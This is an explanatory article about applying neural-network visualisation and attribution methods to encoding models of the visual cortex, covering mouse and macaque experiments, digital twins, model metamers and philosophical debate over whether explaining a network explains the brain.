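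People's ratings of their own understanding do not reliably show whether a map has misled them. In the experiment with the curves, 59% of participants with perfect maps agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With the two worst kinds of map, 40% and 37% still agreed, although their predictions were barely better than guesses. Baer and colleagues found that higher ratings went with better predictions only when the maps were fully correct. Researchers still use such ratings. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), for example, asked 65 graduate students how far they trusted a classification on the basis of its map, and whether the map was sufficient to understand the decision. Their answers measure the map's plausibility rather than its faithfulness to the model.

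People's preference for explanations that select a few causes also has limits. Miller describes an experiment in which Kulesza and colleagues varied whether a song recommendation program's explanations were correct and whether they covered all the causes. People liked correct but incomplete explanations least, and they learned more about the program from complete explanations that contained some errors. A short answer may settle a single question but leave someone with a poor understanding of how the system works.

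### Everyday questions and general ones

Miller limits his survey to everyday explanation, which deals with why a particular thing happened and is what the driver, the patient and the loan applicant want. A researcher studying a network more often wants a general account, such as what a channel responds to across thousands of images, or how networks of a certain design recognise objects. Her question resembles the plain-fact questions that Van Bouwel and Weber describe. It may have no foil, and one or two selected causes would not answer it. She may need a long attribution graph that would overwhelm a driver.

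A researcher studying a network probably shares the general preference for simple explanations that cover a lot. Williams and colleagues asked one group of people to explain categories to themselves while learning them, and another group just to think aloud. The explainers became better at classifying examples that fitted the general pattern and worse at classifying exceptions. A researcher looking for a simple account of a network could likewise overlook the exceptions, especially if Lillicrap and Kording are right that most of what the network has learned is detail that no short rule can capture.

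## Using these tools on models of the brain

Neuroscientists want to know what a neuron in the visual cortex responds to across all the images an animal might see. They can show an animal only a few thousand images in one session, and they cannot run backpropagation through living tissue. But they can use their recordings to train a network that predicts the neuron's responses, and then apply visualisation and attribution methods to the network. They still have to test any findings on the animal to learn whether they hold for the neuron as well as the network.

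### How a network becomes a model of a brain area

A common starting point is a network that has already learned to classify photographs. Researchers show the same images to the animal and to the network. For each recorded neuron, they use regression to find the weighted sum of one layer's activations that best matches the neuron's responses:

r̂(x) = β₀ + β₁u₁(x) + β₂u₂(x) + …

Here r̂(x) is the predicted response to image x, the u's are the activations of the network's units and the β's are the fitted weights. The network and these weights together form an encoding model. In a well-known result described in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018), Yamins and colleagues used this method to compare the layers of one network. The middle layers best predicted activity in V4, and the top layers best predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex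 (IT).

A regression with thousands of weights can fit almost any set of recordings, so researchers score the model on images left out of the fitting. They also allow for noise, because a neuron's response varies even when the image stays the same. They show some images many times to estimate how well a perfect model could do. If a perfect model would reach a correlation of 0.8 with the recordings and the actual model reaches 0.6, its normalised score is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

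A score also has to be compared with a baseline. Storrs and Kriegeskorte point out that raw pixel values, and even networks with random weights, predict a small but significant part of the activity in sensory areas.

Representational similarity analysis compares a network with a brain area without matching units to neurons. Researchers measure how much the brain area's responses differ between the images in each pair, do the same for the network's activations, and correlate the two lists of differences. For example, the differences in the brain might be 0.2 for a cat and a dog, 0.8 for a dog and a car, and 0.9 for a cat and a car. If the network's differences are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, the pairs are in the same order in both lists and the rank correlation is 1. This method avoids fitting thousands of weights, but it does not predict the response of any particular neuron. Activation maximisation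 needs such a prediction, so the studies below use encoding models or work with the neuron directly.

According to *Hand-Engineered Image-Computable Models Can Still Outperform DNNs in V1 Similarity* (Mendki, Srivastava and Soni, 2026), networks that classified photographs more accurately used to be better models of the brain, but recent work suggests that the best classifiers are becoming worse models. Many researchers now train networks directly on neural recordings instead.

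### Generating an image and showing it to the animal

Activation maximisation can be applied to an encoding model simply by maximising the neuron's predicted response instead of a unit's activation. The experimenter then shows the final image to the animal and records whether the real neuron responds as predicted. This check is needed because the search can exploit the model's errors, which may be large for images unlike those in its training data. An artificial unit doesn't need the check because the search uses the unit's actual activation, so the image it finds does excite the unit, even if it looks like static.

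In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) carried out the whole procedure in mice. On the first day, they showed 5,000 natural images to each of five awake mice and recorded over 2,000 neurons per mouse in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Overnight, they trained a network with three convolutional layers shared by all the neurons and a separate weighted sum for each neuron. The network also used the mouse's eye position, pupil size and running. On new images, it scored 77.8% of the maximum possible.

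They then generated images for 150 neurons in each mouse and showed them to the same neurons over the following days. The textbook view is that V1 neurons respond best to Gabor patches, which are blurred stripes at a particular angle. The generated images instead contained sharp corners, checkerboards, curved strokes and irregular dotted textures. To find out whether these details mattered, Walker and colleagues compared each neuron's generated image with several alternatives:

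| Alternative image | Neurons that responded more to the generated image | Significantly more | Significantly less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best image according to a linear model | 569 of 750 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 131 of 150 | 93 | 2 |
| Best of 5,000 natural images, cropped to the same area | 114 of 150 | 52 | 11 |
| The same natural image, uncropped | 102 of 150 | 62 | 11 |

The comparison with Gabor patches is the most important, because it shows that decades of experiments with striped patterns had missed stronger stimuli for most of these neurons. The generated images' advantage over natural images was less consistent. The best natural crops also closely resembled the generated images, which suggests that the unexpected features are common in natural scenes and did not come from the search. Walker and colleagues had selected neurons that responded reliably and their models predicted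 reasonably well, so the figures may not apply to V1 as a whole.

The linear model's image excited the neurons less than the generated image did, but it predicted their responses better when used as a filter. The image that most excites a neuron is therefore a poor summary of how the neuron responds to other images, as the theorem about minima and maxima would suggest.

In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used a network to generate images for recording sites in V4 of the macaque brain. The images raised the activity of the chosen sites above the levels seen with natural images. They also tried to control whole populations of sites, setting the activity of each one independently. This is harder than exciting a single site because an image that excites one is likely to excite others with similar preferences. They describe their control as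 imperfect but better than anyone had achieved before.

### Searching without a model of the neuron

Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, avoided the risk of model errors by using the neuron's own responses to guide the search. Their generator, like the one in DGN-AM, turns a code of 4,096 numbers into an image. They changed the codes with a genetic algorithm because a neuron provides no gradient.

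Each experiment started with 40 random grey textures. A monkey looked at each image for a tenth of a second while the researchers counted the neuron's spikes, the electrical pulses it uses to signal. The program kept the ten codes with the highest counts and created 30 more by combining and randomly altering successful codes. It repeated this for up to 250 generations, which took one to three hours, depending on how long the monkey was willing to look.

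Ponce and colleagues ran 46 experiments in the inferior temporal cortex of six monkeys, recording from single neurons or small groups. The response to the generated images rose significantly in 45 of the experiments, with average gains of 25 to 84 spikes per second in different animals. Responses to a fixed set of reference images, shown throughout, stayed about the same or fell slightly, so the neurons had not become more active overall. In 25 experiments, the strongest response to a generated image differed significantly from the strongest response to a reference image, and the response to the generated image was larger in 24 of them.

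The images generated for one neuron repeatedly showed a brown object topped by a smaller pink or brown region with dark spots. Ponce and colleagues later showed this neuron 2,550 natural images, and half of the ten that excited it most were of a monkey's head and torso. Another recording site produced images resembling a member of staff in a protective mask and gown, whom the monkey saw every day. Other images did not resemble any nameable object, and no experimenter would have thought to include them in a test set. Earlier studies had found neurons in the posterior part of this region that responded to simple features such as colours, gratings or single eyes, whereas the generated images usually showed whole objects with several features in a particular arrangement.

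These images could reflect the generator as well as the neuron. Ponce and colleagues therefore tested the method in V1 of a seventh monkey, where they could measure each recording site's preferred angle independently using gratings. The angles in the generated images had an average correlation of 0.59 with these measurements, compared with 0.01 when the team paired images and sites at random.

They also checked whether the generated images helped predict responses to new photographs. For several recording sites, they used the activations in one layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, to find photographs that were similar to the generated image, moderately similar or very different. The sites responded most to the generated images, then to the similar photographs, and least to the others. This is better evidence than a strong response alone, because it shows that the generated image contains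 information about how the site responds to other images.

The results also complicate the standard finding that neurons in this part of the brain keep their preferences when an object moves, turns or changes size. Their order of preference was less stable for generated images than for natural ones. A neuron's apparent tolerance may therefore depend on how well the test images match its preferences.

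Searching for the image that most strongly excites a neuron can take hours of a recording session, whereas an encoding model can generate such images for hundreds of neurons overnight. The model can also generate images for other purposes, which has become more important as models have improved.

### Digital twins

A digital twin is an encoding model accurate enough for researchers to run experiments on it in place of the animal. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) built one for the mouse visual cortex in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*. They recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice that watched natural videos, and trained the main part of the network on over 900 minutes of recordings from eight of the mice. For a new mouse, they kept this part fixed and fitted only the parts that account for the mouse's eye position, behaviour and individual neurons.

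Sharing data between animals this way reduced the recording time each new mouse needed. Models that used the shared part reached a median normalised score of 0.65 on new videos with less than 30 minutes of recordings per mouse, while models trained on one mouse alone needed over an hour.

Wang and colleagues also tested the models on kinds of stimuli absent from the training data, including static photographs, drifting Gabor patches, flashing dots and fields of moving dots. The shared part improved predictions for all of them. For drifting Gabor patches, 16 minutes of natural video was enough for a median score above 0.55. These results matter for visualisation because generated images are also unlike the training data, but accurate predictions for moving dots do not guarantee accurate predictions for every image a search might find.

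Researchers can use a twin to continue experiments when the animal is no longer available. In the MICrONS project, researchers recorded neurons in a mouse and then mapped the anatomy of the same tissue at nanometre resolution, which destroyed the tissue. A model fitted to the recordings can still predict how those neurons would have responded to new images, and researchers can compare the predictions with the wiring.

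A twin's internal parameters need careful interpretation. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, which used the MICrONS data, found that the model tended to place neurons' receptive fields (the part of the screen to which each neuron responds) closer to the centre of the screen than a classical method did. But when the researchers applied the classical method to the model's predicted responses, the positions closely matched those from the animal. Running the same experiment on the model and the animal is therefore a fairer comparison than reading a parameter from inside the model.

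Researchers have also begun to build twins of earlier stages of vision. *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus* models the nerve endings that carry signals from the retina to the superior colliculus, a visual area in the midbrain. The model accounts for time, so the study could generate a short video for each nerve ending instead of a still image. Many of the videos suggested sensitivity to complex motion, and their spatial patterns often extended beyond the textbook retinal pattern of a small spot with a contrasting surround.

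### Many images for one neuron

One optimal image cannot show which changes a neuron ignores. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, therefore generated 20 images for each neuron, making them as different from one another as possible while keeping every predicted response high:

r̂(xᵢ) ≥ 0.85 × r̂(best image), for each of the 20 images xᵢ

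The first tests of the method used two kinds of simulated cell with known properties, and it gave correct results for both. For a "simple" cell, which responds to stripes in one exact position, it produced 20 nearly identical images. For a "complex" cell, which responds to stripes at the same angle in any position, the stripes shifted from one image to the next.

Some real V1 neurons in mice resembled one or the other of these cells, but many behaved in a way that nobody had described before. In one part of the receptive field, the 20 images all had the same coarse pattern, while in the other they had different pieces of the same fine texture. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance. They suggest that it could help a mouse detect the edge of an object where a fine texture meets a coarser one.

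The researchers tested the images on 500 neurons in eight mice. On average, the varied images produced 75% (±3) of the response to the best image, less than the 85% required in the model, so the model slightly overestimated their effect. Other images that differed from the best one by the same amount produced much weaker responses, which shows that the neurons tolerate only particular changes of that size.

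Ding and colleagues checked whether the mice could see the differences between the images, because the apparent invariance would be trivial if they could not. They trained a classifier to use the activity of many V1 neurons to identify which of two images a mouse was viewing. Its median accuracy was 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. V1 activity therefore carried information about the differences, even though individual neurons responded strongly to both images.

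The researchers chose neurons with unusually varied images for these tests, so the results do not show how common the pattern is. Still, the method deals with a weakness of ordinary feature visualisation that *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* addressed in artificial networks, and it adds a check on the real neurons.

Not all recent work includes such a check. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* uses twins of macaque V1 and V4 to study which images excite a neuron and which suppress it. The researchers screened over a million images per neuron, far more than they could have shown to a monkey. They acknowledge that their conclusions are based mainly on predicted responses, and they tested the selected images on other models to support those conclusions. Agreement between models makes it less likely that a result comes from an error in just one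 of them, but models trained on the same recordings can share errors.

### Images for regions of the human brain

Experiments on people usually use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen. An fMRI scan divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, each containing a great many neurons, so an encoding model predicts the response of a voxel or a whole region instead of a single neuron.

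Such models can be accurate enough to identify what a person is watching. *Compression-enabled interpretability of voxelwise encoding models* describes a test with 598 film clips not used in training. The researchers predicted the brain activity for every clip and chose the clip whose predicted activity best matched the scan. Guessing would be right less than 0.2% of the time, but the full model was right 91% of the time and the best compressed version 93%. On a second dataset, the figures were 81.6% and 87%. Compressing a model to make it easier to study therefore need not make it less accurate.

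*NeuroGen* (Gu, Jamison and colleagues, 2021) applied activation maximisation to human fMRI, generating images optimised to activate the brain. The image generator can also be a diffusion model. At each step, the gradient of a brain region's predicted response steers the image, as the gradient of a feature's activation does in EnergyDPS. The generator's influence on the result is a greater concern here than with single neurons, because a region's response sums over neurons that respond most strongly to different things. Many images may therefore produce nearly the same prediction, and the generator's own biases then determine which of them appears.

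### Compact models of V4

A digital twin can predict a neuron's responses and still be as hard to understand as any other deep network. In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by compressing a 60-million-parameter model of macaque V4 into versions 5,000 times smaller with similar accuracy. They found that models of V1 and the inferior temporal cortex could also be compressed a great deal.

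Their preprint, *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex* (2023), explains the method. The large model learned from 44 recording sessions with three monkeys and explained about 60% of the variation in V4 responses, after correction for noise. The best network trained only to classify photographs explained 45%. Cowley and colleagues used the large model to predict each neuron's responses to 12 million images, and trained a small network to reproduce those predictions. They then removed the small network's filters (here, the sets of weights that define its channels) one at a time until its accuracy began to fall. The median compact model had 164 filters and explained 55% of the variation. A small network trained directly on the recordings explained only 11%, because there were too few recordings.

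To test the compact models, Cowley and colleagues used them to choose or generate images for 78 neurons in two monkeys, and compared the neurons' responses with those to ordinary images:

| Images | Average change in response |
|---|---|
| Best of 500,000 photographs, according to the model | +137% (±9) |
| Generated to maximise the predicted response | +153% (±11) |
| Photographs altered slightly to raise the predicted response | +84% (±6) |
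| Photographs altered slightly to lower the predicted response | −33% (±3) |

The last two rows compare the altered photographs with the originals. The changes were small enough that the pictures still looked much the same to a person, so it is impressive that they moved the real responses in the predicted directions.

The generated images did only about as well as the best photographs, although the models had predicted they would do better. Cowley and colleagues conclude that the models were overconfident about images unlike photographs. Generated images had beaten photographs more often in the mouse experiments, but Walker and colleagues had searched only 5,000 photographs. The smaller collection may explain only part of the difference, because the species and brain area also differed. A large collection of photographs is still a strong alternative to image generation for neurons, as it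 was in the experiments with people.

### Tracing a response to dots through the model

Attribution has two uses in brain research. One is to score the inputs of a network that decodes brain activity, for example by predicting an imagined movement from an electroencephalogram (EEG). The resulting heat map over the electrodes can highlight sensors that only help cancel noise, as Haufe and colleagues showed for linear weights. The other use is to score the internal parts of an encoding model, to show how it computes a neuron's predicted response. Cowley and colleagues did this for a compact model that responded most to a few small dots.

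They removed one filter at a time and measured whether the model still distinguished dots of different sizes. A filter scored 0 if removing it made no difference and 1 if the model no longer distinguished the sizes at all. One filter in the fourth layer scored close to 1, but almost all the filters in the first three layers scored below 0.5. Taken alone, this result could suggest that the earlier layers hardly mattered.

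Removing filters one at a time can miss a computation that several of them share, just as deleting a cat's ears from an image may have no effect while its whiskers are visible. Cowley and colleagues therefore removed the third layer's 54 filters cumulatively, at each step choosing the one whose removal did the least damage. The model could still distinguish dot sizes after losing 40 of them. Only about ten filters contributed strongly, and they examined the six most important.

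Four of these filters respond to the curved corners of a dot, one for each corner. When the dot is small, their outputs overlap, and the sum is large enough to pass through the rectifier. When the dot is large, the corners are too far apart for the outputs to overlap. The other two filters respond to long edges and reduce the sum, which further suppresses the response to large dots. A tiny dot produces too little activity to pass through the rectifier. No filter in the model detects a complete dot, though one might have expected the model to have such a filter.

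The ablations are direct evidence of how the model works, because the researchers changed its parts and measured the effect. Recordings confirmed that V4 contains neurons that respond similarly to dots. But neither result shows that the brain combines corners as the model does, and Cowley and colleagues present the mechanism as a hypothesis about the circuit. Researchers could test it by finding and silencing corner-sensitive cells that send signals to a dot-selective neuron. In 2018, Barrett and colleagues described silencing single neurons in a living brain as technically difficult, but thought that methods for controlling cells with light might change that.

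## Whether explaining the model explains the brain

Cowley and colleagues showed that their compact model of V4 detects small dots by combining filters that respond to a dot's corners. It is tempting to conclude that V4 detects dots in the same way. The reasoning has three steps:

1. The network predicts the responses of the brain area.
2. An explanation tool shows how the network computes its predictions.
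3. Therefore, the brain area computes its responses in the same way.

An explanation of a model explains the brain only if systems that respond alike must also compute alike. When researchers generate an image from a model and show it to an animal, they test which images excite a neuron, but not how the neuron's inputs produce the response.

### Different networks, same predictions

Suppose a neuron responds to eyes. One network has a unit for eyes, with activation u₁, and a unit for fur, with activation u₂. Another network has two units that each respond to a mixture:

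v₁ = u₁ + u₂

v₂ = u₁ + 2u₂

With the first network, an encoding model's best prediction of the neuron's response is u₁. With the second, it is 2v₁ − v₂, which equals u₁. The two models make the same prediction for every possible image, so recording this neuron cannot distinguish them. Activation maximisation also gives them the same preferred image. But attribution to the units would attribute the prediction to a single eye detector in the first model and to a weighted difference of two mixtures in the second.

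It is also uncertain which part of a network corresponds to which part of the brain. Popular benchmarks compare one layer with one brain area. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* reports that units from several layers, often two or three, predicted the responses of V4 neurons better than a single layer did. The best layers often differed between natural and synthetic images.

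A model can also predict data accurately without learning the principle behind them. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* gives the example of a transformer trained on simulated orbits, which predicted how planets move but did not learn the laws that govern them.

### Images that match only for the network

To recognise objects, a visual system must ignore some differences between images, such as changes in lighting. A network that works like human vision should ignore the same differences. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) tested this by generating model metamers, which are images that differ physically but produce almost the same activations at one stage of a network.

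The search starts with random noise and changes the pixels of x to match a photograph x₀:

minimise ‖a(x) − a(x₀)‖

Here a(x) is the list of activations at the chosen stage. Later stages receive their input from this one, so their activations match too, and the network gives both images the same label. If human vision ignored the same differences as the network, people would also recognise the same object in both.

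In the first experiment, 22 people sorted photographs and metamers into 16 categories. Metamers from early stages resembled the original photographs, but many from late stages looked like noise, and people's accuracy on them fell almost to chance. The five networks in this experiment ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 11th and 59th on a benchmark for predicting brain responses, so a high score on that benchmark did not rule out the problem. The same problem occurred with two networks that recognise spoken words, which correctly identified generated sounds that people could not.

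Feather and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations for the unrecognisable metamers. The searches had matched the activations closely. Networks trained without labels and networks trained to rely less on texture also produced unrecognisable metamers. Adversarial training, in which a network learns to classify images altered to fool it, made the metamers easier to recognise, while training with random alterations of the same size did not. But even after adversarial training, people recognised late-stage metamers less well than photographs.

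Adding a smoothness penalty to the search also helped, though less than adversarial training did. Feather and colleagues left such image priors out of their main experiments because they wanted to find out what the network itself is insensitive to.

Other networks also tended to fail on the metamers that people could not recognise, so much of the mismatch seems specific to each network rather than a consequence of learning to recognise objects. As a precaution, researchers can check whether an explanation holds for several networks that predict the brain equally well, although networks trained in similar ways may share the same error.

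The experiments measured what people recognised, not activity in a particular brain area, so they do not show where in the brain the mismatch arises. A network could fail this test and still compute some responses, such as those to dots, the way V4 does. The result is evidence against inferring a shared mechanism from prediction scores alone, but it does not count against every mechanism found in a network.

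### Images on which networks disagree

Comparing networks with one another can also expose hidden differences. Storrs and Kriegeskorte suggested using algorithms to choose the stimuli that best distinguish between competing models. Tal Golan, Prashant Raju and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte did this in 2020 using "controversial stimuli". For example, they might generate an image that one network confidently classifies as a 3 and another as a 7. A person's answer then counts against at least one of the networks. An ordinary 3 that both networks classify correctly would not help determine which is more like a person.

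In one study, people viewed handwritten digits and small photographs of objects, and rated how likely each image was to show each category. Networks that had learned what images of each category typically look like predicted people's judgements better than networks trained only to assign labels. None of the networks fully explained the judgements.

### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Even if a network did compute like the brain, the tools used to explain it might give the wrong account. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested standard neuroscience methods on a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers already understand completely. The chip has 3,510 transistors, and a close variant of it ran an early Atari game console. They treated starting up each of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as a "behaviour"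 of the chip.

| Method | Finding | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | There is only one physical type |
| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,560 were necessary for every game, 1,565 for none, and the rest for only some games | Transistors carry out simple operations, not particular games |
| Measuring each transistor's preferences | A few were strongly tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel | Those examined were not directly related to the pixel's brightness |
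| Averaging activity within regions | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity predicts another's | Some real influences, but in *Pitfall* no influence of the accumulator on the registers | The accumulator does influence the registers |
| Reducing all the activity to six components | Some components matched the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but they explain little about how the chip processes information |

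Many of these findings described the data accurately. Removing one transistor stops only *Donkey Kong*, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the chip contains a "*Donkey Kong* transistor". None of the methods revealed how the chip fetches, decodes and executes instructions.

Jonas and Kording accept that a brain differs greatly from a microprocessor. They also suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation, because starting a game involves many operations at once. This is one reason for more confidence in the dot mechanism, since Cowley and colleagues studied one narrow response in a small model. They also traced how the filters worked together, instead of just listing the ones that mattered.

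The microprocessor study did not test activation maximisation or attribution. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) argues that artificial networks are a better testing ground than a microprocessor because their units work more like neurons. Nobody knows in advance how a trained network works, so researchers cannot unconsciously steer a method towards the right answer. They can still check the answer by using it to predict the result of a new experiment on the network.

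Lindsay cites two results that should make neuroscientists cautious. Several studies found that how selectively single units respond matters much less to a network's performance than neuroscientists had assumed, and that strong selectivity can even accompany worse performance. Another study found that the patterns measured by representational similarity analysis depend partly on features of a network unrelated to its function, so two systems could carry out the same computation and still look different in that analysis.

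### Understanding the learning instead of the result

Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a trained network has a short description, and they extend this doubt to the brain. People know roughly 30,000 categories of objects, and most of what they know about each comes from experience. The genome has only about 20,000 genes, most of them not specific to the brain, so the rules by which a brain develops and learns may be much simpler than the brain that results.

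Some neuroscientists hope to summarise the brain the way physicists summarise a gas, using quantities like temperature and pressure that describe the combined effect of its atoms. Lillicrap and Kording reply that atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose traces of their past, whereas each neuron may be unique and may reflect the animal's whole life. They expect compact models only for simpler functions, such as the reflex that keeps the gaze steady when the head moves.

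They therefore recommend asking which architecture, objective and learning rule would produce the responses that neuroscientists record. Explanation tools can still help if they are used to compare networks that differ in just one of these respects. In the metamer experiments, which made similar comparisons, removing the labels from training had little effect on how recognisable the late-stage metamers were, but adding adversarial examples had a large effect.

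Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, objects to requiring that explanations be compact. Whether scientists find a theory manageable depends on their training and concepts, which change. The true explanation of a brain process may also be complicated. Lindsay adds that researchers can reasonably hope for a description shorter than a list of every weight and activation. If long study of artificial networks shows that no such description exists, neuroscientists would have good reason to reconsider what they expect to find in the brain.

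Storrs and Kriegeskorte see a trained network as a way to do experiments that are impossible in an animal, such as retraining it in a different environment. Their best example is a network that Gonçalves and Welchman trained to judge depth from the slightly different views of two eyes. The standard difficulty is matching the points in the two views that come from the same point on an object. Gonçalves and Welchman traced the weights and found that the network mostly suppressed false matches instead of detecting true ones. They turned this strategy into a short mathematical model, which reproduced several previously unexplained features of human depth perception.

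This case is much stronger than an inference from prediction scores, because the mechanism explained facts about people that earlier theories had not. But it does not refute Lillicrap and Kording, because judging depth from two views is a narrow problem with a general geometrical solution, while recognising balloons requires specific knowledge of them.

### Whether accuracy costs understanding

Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, argues that the networks that best predict neurons give scientists less understanding than older, less accurate models did. She uses the philosopher Henk de Regt's test, under which a theory is intelligible if scientists can foresee its typical consequences without exact calculation.

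An early model of the motor cortex, which controls movement, passes this test. The model adds up the neurons' preferred directions, weighting each by how fast its neuron is firing. If a neuron that prefers "down" fires rapidly and one that prefers "left" fires moderately, anyone can see that the predicted movement is down and slightly to the left. The model relies on the false assumption that every preferred direction is equally common. A recurrent network predicts movements better, but its builders cannot foresee its output in this way.

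Models of vision have changed similarly. Early ones added up the light falling on different parts of a neuron's receptive field. They predicted responses to dots and bars fairly well but failed on natural images. Convolutional networks predict responses to natural images much better.

Chirimuuta doubts that explanation tools can remove the trade-off. Even if researchers could write out a trained network's equation, it would have too many interacting terms for anyone to foresee its behaviour. She also argues that such a network predicts a neuron's response but does not explain why the neuron computes this function rather than another. Miller considers this kind of contrast central to explanation. Some older models did offer a reason, for example that a certain function encodes visual information efficiently. Chirimuuta concludes that a deliberately simplified model can provide understanding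 even though it is partly false.

Her argument covers networks that researchers use only to find the mathematical relation between stimuli or movements and neural responses. She does not extend it to every network meant to represent the brain's structure.

Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, accept that more accurate models may be harder to understand, but they distinguish understanding a model from using it to understand the brain. In their example, a system's behaviour depends on five factors. Bob's model includes only two, and he understands it perfectly, but it predicts badly. Alice's model includes all five. When she uses it, she makes mistakes and leaves one factor out, but she still predicts better than Bob. Crook and Kästner conclude that Alice understands the system better.

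The example shows that a partial grasp of a good model can be more useful than a complete grasp of a poor one. But it measures understanding mainly by accurate prediction, which Chirimuuta argues is not enough. Crook and Kästner's own definition of understanding also includes answering a wide range of questions about a system and knowing how to change its behaviour, neither of which the example tests.

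The compact models of V4 predict almost as well as the much larger original, which suggests that researchers can at least reduce the trade-off. However, the typical compact model still has far too many filters for anyone to predict its responses at a glance.

Crook and Kästner also argue, more practically, that explanation tools can suggest what to look for in the brain. They propose a cycle in which researchers train a network on a task that animals perform, compare its behaviour with existing evidence, and use explanation tools to find out how it works. The researchers then turn their findings into hypotheses about the brain and test these with conventional experiments.

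They cite work on the curve detectors in GoogLeNet to show that the explanation step is possible. The detectors involve more than 50,000 weights, but researchers described their algorithm in a few sentences and rebuilt that part of the network by hand.

For the next step, they cite Willeke and colleagues, who generated preferred images for V4 neurons in macaques. Groups of neurons preferred eye-like shapes, fur, grids or curves, and their preferred images strikingly resembled those for units in GoogLeNet. Willeke and colleagues suggested using networks like GoogLeNet to predict how groups of V4 neurons encode colour boundaries, then testing the predictions in living animals. The resemblance makes these predictions worth testing, but only recordings from the animals could confirm them.

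### What counts as explaining vision

Some philosophers and neuroscientists hold that deep networks explain vision because they capture the visual system's organisation in simplified form. Others consider them purely predictive. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues argue in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* that much of this disagreement comes from asking too vague a question. People who think an explanation must describe causes accurately will judge a network differently from people who think it need only provide insight. The answer also depends on whether the network is meant to explain a neuron's response, colour vision or object recognition.

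Colaço and colleagues also ask researchers to specify which features of a network they think the brain shares. For example, the proposal that V4 combines corners to detect dots would be wrong if V4 did not combine corners, but it could still be right if V4 did not have one kind of cell for each of the model's filters.

The same standard applies to the common claim that successive layers of a network correspond to successive areas of the visual system. Sexton and Love tested this by mapping recorded brain activity onto the layers of a network and checking how well the network then classified images. Even activity from the early visual areas reproduced the network's normal performance only when mapped onto a late layer. This is evidence against matching the layers to the areas in order, but networks may still explain something about vision.

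Colaço and colleagues expect any one model to provide only part of an explanation. Neuroscientists, for example, explain a nerve cell's electrical pulse with several models, including models of the channels in the cell's membrane and of the voltage across the membrane. Similarly, a network that does not accurately describe the activity of neurons in the visual system could still help explain how that system learns.

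They also distinguish two things that can be hard to understand, the network itself and its relation to the brain. Visualisation and attribution mainly help with the network. In the example of eyes and fur, these methods could show that v₁ and v₂ each respond to a mixture of the two, but not whether anything in the brain corresponds to the subtraction 2v₁ − v₂.
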